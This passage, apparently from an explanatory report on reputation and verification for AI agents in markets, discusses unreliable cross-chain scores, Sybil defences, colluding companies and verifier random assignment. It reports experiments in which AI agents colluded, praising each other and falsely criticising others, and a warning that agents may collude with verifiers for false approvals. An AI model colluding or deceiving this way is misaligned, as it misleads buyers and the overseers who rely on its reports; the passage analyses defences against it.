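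A high score on BSC gives a buyer on Base no reason to expect a high score there, but this does not show that agents behave differently on each chain. On BSC, nearly all of the 159 agents scored between 90 and 100, so their scores could hardly distinguish good agents from bad ones. The chains' ratings also measure different things, many come from reviewers the study flagged as coordinated, and nobody verified that the linked registrations belong to the same agent.

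TAP would combine an agent's scores from several chains into one. Xiong and colleagues recommend making the scores on each chain reliable first, since a combined score would spread manipulation from the weakest chain to the others.

### Real companies that praise each other

In the examples so far, every report has been true. Now suppose ten real companies agree to give one another top ratings. They have separate owners, valid credentials and their own bonds, so a Sybil defence has no false identity to detect.

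Preventing Sybil attacks still limits the damage. If each reviewer counts only once, ten friendly companies can raise D's beta score from 0.33 to 0.64 (14/22), well below the 0.96 it reached with 200 fake customers. D also has to persuade each company to take part, and any of them might reveal the scheme.

Zhu and colleagues tested a small version of this problem by adding two colluding agents to the donation game. The pair praised each other, falsely criticised the rest and never helped anyone. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping the pair. Colluders in a market would be harder to expose, since they could serve most customers well and lie only about each other. A new buyer like the freight company would also have no experience to compare with the reports.

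It could instead compare the ratings D gets from its regular partners with those from everyone else. A large gap is a reason to investigate but not proof, because companies that work well together will also rate each other highly.

Chishti and colleagues warn that agents may also collude with verifiers to get false approvals, and they suggest assigning verifiers at random and having others repeat the check. Suppose a tenth of all verifiers collude with D. If D chooses its own verifier, it can pick a colluder, and a false reading always passes. If the market draws three at random and follows the majority, a false reading passes only when at least two of them collude, which happens with probability 0.1³ + 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.8 per cent. But random assignment needs a large pool of qualified verifiers, and the only companies able to check readings from a small harbour may be D's partners and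 competitors.
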